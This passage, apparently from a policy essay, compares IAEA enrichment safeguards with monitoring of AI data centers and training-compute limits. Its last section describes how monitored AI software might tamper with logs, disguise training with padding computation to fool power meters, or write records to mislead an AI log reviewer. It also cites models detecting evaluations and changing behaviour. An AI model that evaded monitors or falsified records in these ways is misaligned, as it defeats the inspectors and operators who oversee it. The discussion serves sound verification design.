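3. The control unit calculates the enrichment as *E* = *Ky*/*p*, where *K* is a constant that technicians set during calibration.
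4. It adds a margin of three standard deviations and checks whether the result still counts as low-enriched.

Suppose the instrument measures 4% enrichment with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The upper bound is then 4.6%, far below the 20% at which uranium counts as highly enriched, so the instrument confirms low enrichment. According to the IAEA handbook, CEMO gives the inspectorate only this go/no-go result. It reports on its own condition twice a day and sends an alarm if it can't confirm low enrichment or develops a fault.

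CEMO's detectors are outside the centrifuge hall, so inspectors can service them without seeing the machines. The developers tested CEMO on eight groups of centrifuges at Capenhurst in England from July 1992, and it reliably detected interruptions in the gas flow. Urenco was particularly concerned about false alarms, because each one would take a lot of work to resolve and would cast doubt on the plant.

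An instrument that reports only yes or no still needs technicians who can see its underlying readings. On one of the eight pipes, uranium deposits on the wall affected the X-ray measurement more than twice as much as the gas did, and CEMO's calibration had to change. A data-center monitor would need similar adjustments, so the agreement would have to specify who may see the underlying readings.

Georges Besse II releases more information but still limits it. The inspectorates get the weights only at agreed intervals, because continuous readings could reveal how well the centrifuges perform. A data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, prevents malicious code on the inspectorates' computers from reaching the plant's controls.

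A data center could have its own yes-or-no monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when training a big model together. The inspectorate would check only that the limit was in place and that nobody had exceeded it. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology and without access to the operator's code, though inspectors would need physical access.

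The operator would lose flexibility in exchange for that secrecy, because a hall with slow connections can't switch to large-scale training when demand changes. The method would therefore be better suited to a data center that only serves customers than to one that trains models.

Arms control inspectors have also checked weapons without seeing what was secret about them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors under the New START treaty counted the objects on the front of a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. It also cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing safeguards information without authorisation since 1970.

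A leak could do more damage in AI than in enrichment. Somebody who steals centrifuge drawings still has to build the centrifuges, but anyone with enough computers can run a model from its stolen weights. This is a reason to send out less data and inspect the monitoring devices more thoroughly, both of which raise the cost.

Revealing less also does not guarantee that a State will cooperate. The IAEA has since developed a successor to CEMO, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, which is more precise and needs no radioactive source, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016). The IAEA first used it in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. When Iran restricted monitoring in February 2021, the agency lost access to data from these monitors and from its electronic seals, the Associated Press reported in *UN watchdog*.

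### What was the job for?

With a completely accurate log, the inspectorate could know that 10,000 chips trained a model for 30 days but still not know whether the operator wanted the model to write advertisements or find weaknesses in power grids, and the model might be able to do both.

Nuclear instruments can't detect intentions either. A research reactor can produce medical isotopes or plutonium for a bomb. One IAEA monitor measures the temperature and flow of a reactor's cooling water to calculate how much energy the reactor has produced. Inspectors can then judge whether the reactor might have made a substantial amount of weapons material, without knowing what its owners intended.

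Nuclear safeguards can rely on measurements of enrichment and quantity because both are closely related to the danger. Uranium at 90% is suitable for a weapon no matter who owns it. An AI agreement could limit the number of operations in a training run, and a log could help verify that limit, but the number of operations is a much poorer guide to what a model can do.

Suppose somebody can give an existing model a dangerous skill by training it further, using 1% of the computation of a 10²⁵-operation run. On 10,000 chips this would take about seven hours. The log would show a small job, and the inspectorate would have no obvious reason to investigate. Ansari points out that developers could also get around a threshold through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

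Baker and colleagues at RAND leave open the problem of showing that a rule addresses the actual risk. They say this problem remains even if an inspectorate can verify that a model used fewer than a given number of operations or scored below a given level on a test.

Testing the model directly would help, but it isn't as reliable as measuring uranium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this. An attested log could help show that evaluators tested the same model that the operator later released, but not that the model behaved normally during the test.

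The comparison with nuclear safeguards holds fairly well for a limit on the amount of computation, but a log can supply only supporting evidence of compliance with a rule about what a model can do or what its owner will use it for.

### Can monitoring keep up with AI?

The IAEA's timeliness goals run from a month to a year, and AI may change too much in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that rate it grows by

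- 12% in one month
- 41% in three months
- 300%, or fourfold, in a year.

The estimate comes from work published before 2026, so it doesn't establish the current rate. It also measures computation rather than ability. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so models could improve faster than these figures suggest.

For a limit on training, the more important comparison is between detection time and the length of a run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10²⁵ operations take about 29 days on 10,000 chips and less than three days on 100,000. An inspectorate with a one-month detection goal might discover the 100,000-chip run several weeks after it ended.

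But the inspectorate could choose a shorter goal. A nuclear inspector often has to travel to the plant and take measurements, while a logging device could report every minute and software could check the reports as they arrived. A goal of one day seems technically reasonable for chips that the inspectorate already monitors, but it would be much harder to achieve for hidden chips.

The limits would also need frequent revision. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. If training computation doubles every six months, a tenfold increase covers only about 20 months of growth. But if algorithms improve quickly, the inspectorate might need to lower the limit, because a smaller run could produce an equally capable model.

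Fast detection is of little use if governments respond slowly, and nuclear safeguards have this weakness too. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the IAEA's Board took 15 months to report it to the Security Council. Training computation would grow more than fivefold over a similar period at the estimated rate. An AI agreement would therefore need to set some responses in advance, such as an immediate inspection or a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

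### Equipment that outlasts the machines it monitors

The IAEA may use the same camera for ten years, while a data center can change its software several times a day and replace its chips well within those ten years. Monitoring equipment that depended on the details of one chip would soon be obsolete.

Urenco's plants changed too. Baker and colleagues at Urenco report that one plant at Capenhurst contained four generations of centrifuge, and that a fourth-generation machine could do about ten times as much enrichment work as a first-generation one. CEMO could monitor the newest machines without connecting to them because it measured the gas in a pipe outside the hall. The wider pipes in newer plants also made the measurement easier.

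A data-center inspectorate could likewise put its devices where the equipment changes slowly, such as on a rack's power supply or the fibres that leave the building. It could then keep the same meter when the operator replaced the chips.

A data center's power readings would be harder to interpret than an enrichment plant's gamma-ray readings. Uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays whichever centrifuge enriched it, but a training job's power use depends on the chip, the software and how efficiently the operator runs them. After a major change to any of these, the inspectorate might need new reference measurements before it could tell one kind of job from another. The RAND paper lists predicting a job's power use from its code and hardware as an unsolved research problem.

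Cyber security adds further work. At Georges Besse II, collecting data from close to the sensors took considerable effort and money, and the partners had to keep adapting to new threats. They began developing the approach in 2008, and the IAEA put it into routine use in November 2020. At the rate Ansari cites, training computation would have doubled 24 times in those 12 years.

Vial and colleagues recommend that the operator, the national authorities and the inspectorates start discussing safeguards as early as possible in the design of a new plant. The same advice would probably save more time in a new data center, where the operator could leave room for meters and sealed cabinets before installing the first rack, but it wouldn't help with existing data centers.

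### No treaty and no inspectors

The IAEA has safeguards agreements with most of the world's States, trained inspectors and more than 60 years of experience, and no AI inspectorate has any of these. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check the computation figures that developers report.

IAEA safeguards also started small. The first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. According to an IAEA history he quotes, States would at first have considered short-notice inspections "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

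He therefore suggests beginning with a limited AI system whose rules are easy to extend. The IAEA's history supports this. The agency could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, but changes that needed approval from national legislatures took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

Governments gave the IAEA much stronger powers only after a serious failure. In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. The model additional protocol followed in 1997, 40 years after the IAEA was founded. An AI inspectorate that developed in the same way might need a similar failure first, and that failure could do more harm than the one in Iraq, where the weapons program ended before it produced a weapon.

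Baker also expected States to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority in 2023. He thought this might change as the risks became more pressing. The lack of an inspectorate is a reason to expect delay, but the monitoring might still work once governments agree to it.

### When the monitored software can act

An inspectorate can't assume that the AI software it monitors will leave the log alone, whereas uranium has no means of tampering with records. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems without authorisation.

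Designing the logging device to withstand tampering by a State, as the IAEA does with its own equipment, would help. Such a device should also be hard for an AI system to defeat, at least while the system is no more capable than the State's experts.

A data diode could add protection by letting records travel from the chip to the logging device while blocking all traffic back. The software then couldn't probe the device by sending it commands and watching the replies. But attestation needs traffic in both directions, because the chip has to answer a challenge. The diode also wouldn't stop a harmful record from exploiting a flaw in the program that reads it.

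A power meter with no data connection to the chip is safer, because the software can change its readings only by changing how much electricity the chip uses. The software could still make training look like ordinary work, for instance by adding pointless calculations that change the pattern of power use. But those calculations would take computing time and electricity, and the rest of the hall's energy balance would have to account for that electricity.

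Scher and Thiergart consider threats from highly capable AI one of the core difficulties of verification. They suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but warn that it may be extremely difficult for future systems.

IAEA safeguards also depend on the operator knowing what its plant is doing. If a seal breaks or a total doesn't balance, inspectors can ask the operator to explain, and a false answer is evidence against the operator. In a data center, software might alter both the operator's records and the inspectorate's. The operator could then make a false declaration in good faith, and seals signed by both sides would still be intact because nobody had opened the sealed equipment.

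An inspectorate that used AI to review the logs would have to protect that AI too, since the monitored software might write records intended to mislead it. Cameras, guarded entrances and separate power meters would be harder for the software to interfere with. They could show that 10,000 chips had been busy while the log listed them as idle, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the operator or the software had falsified the log.
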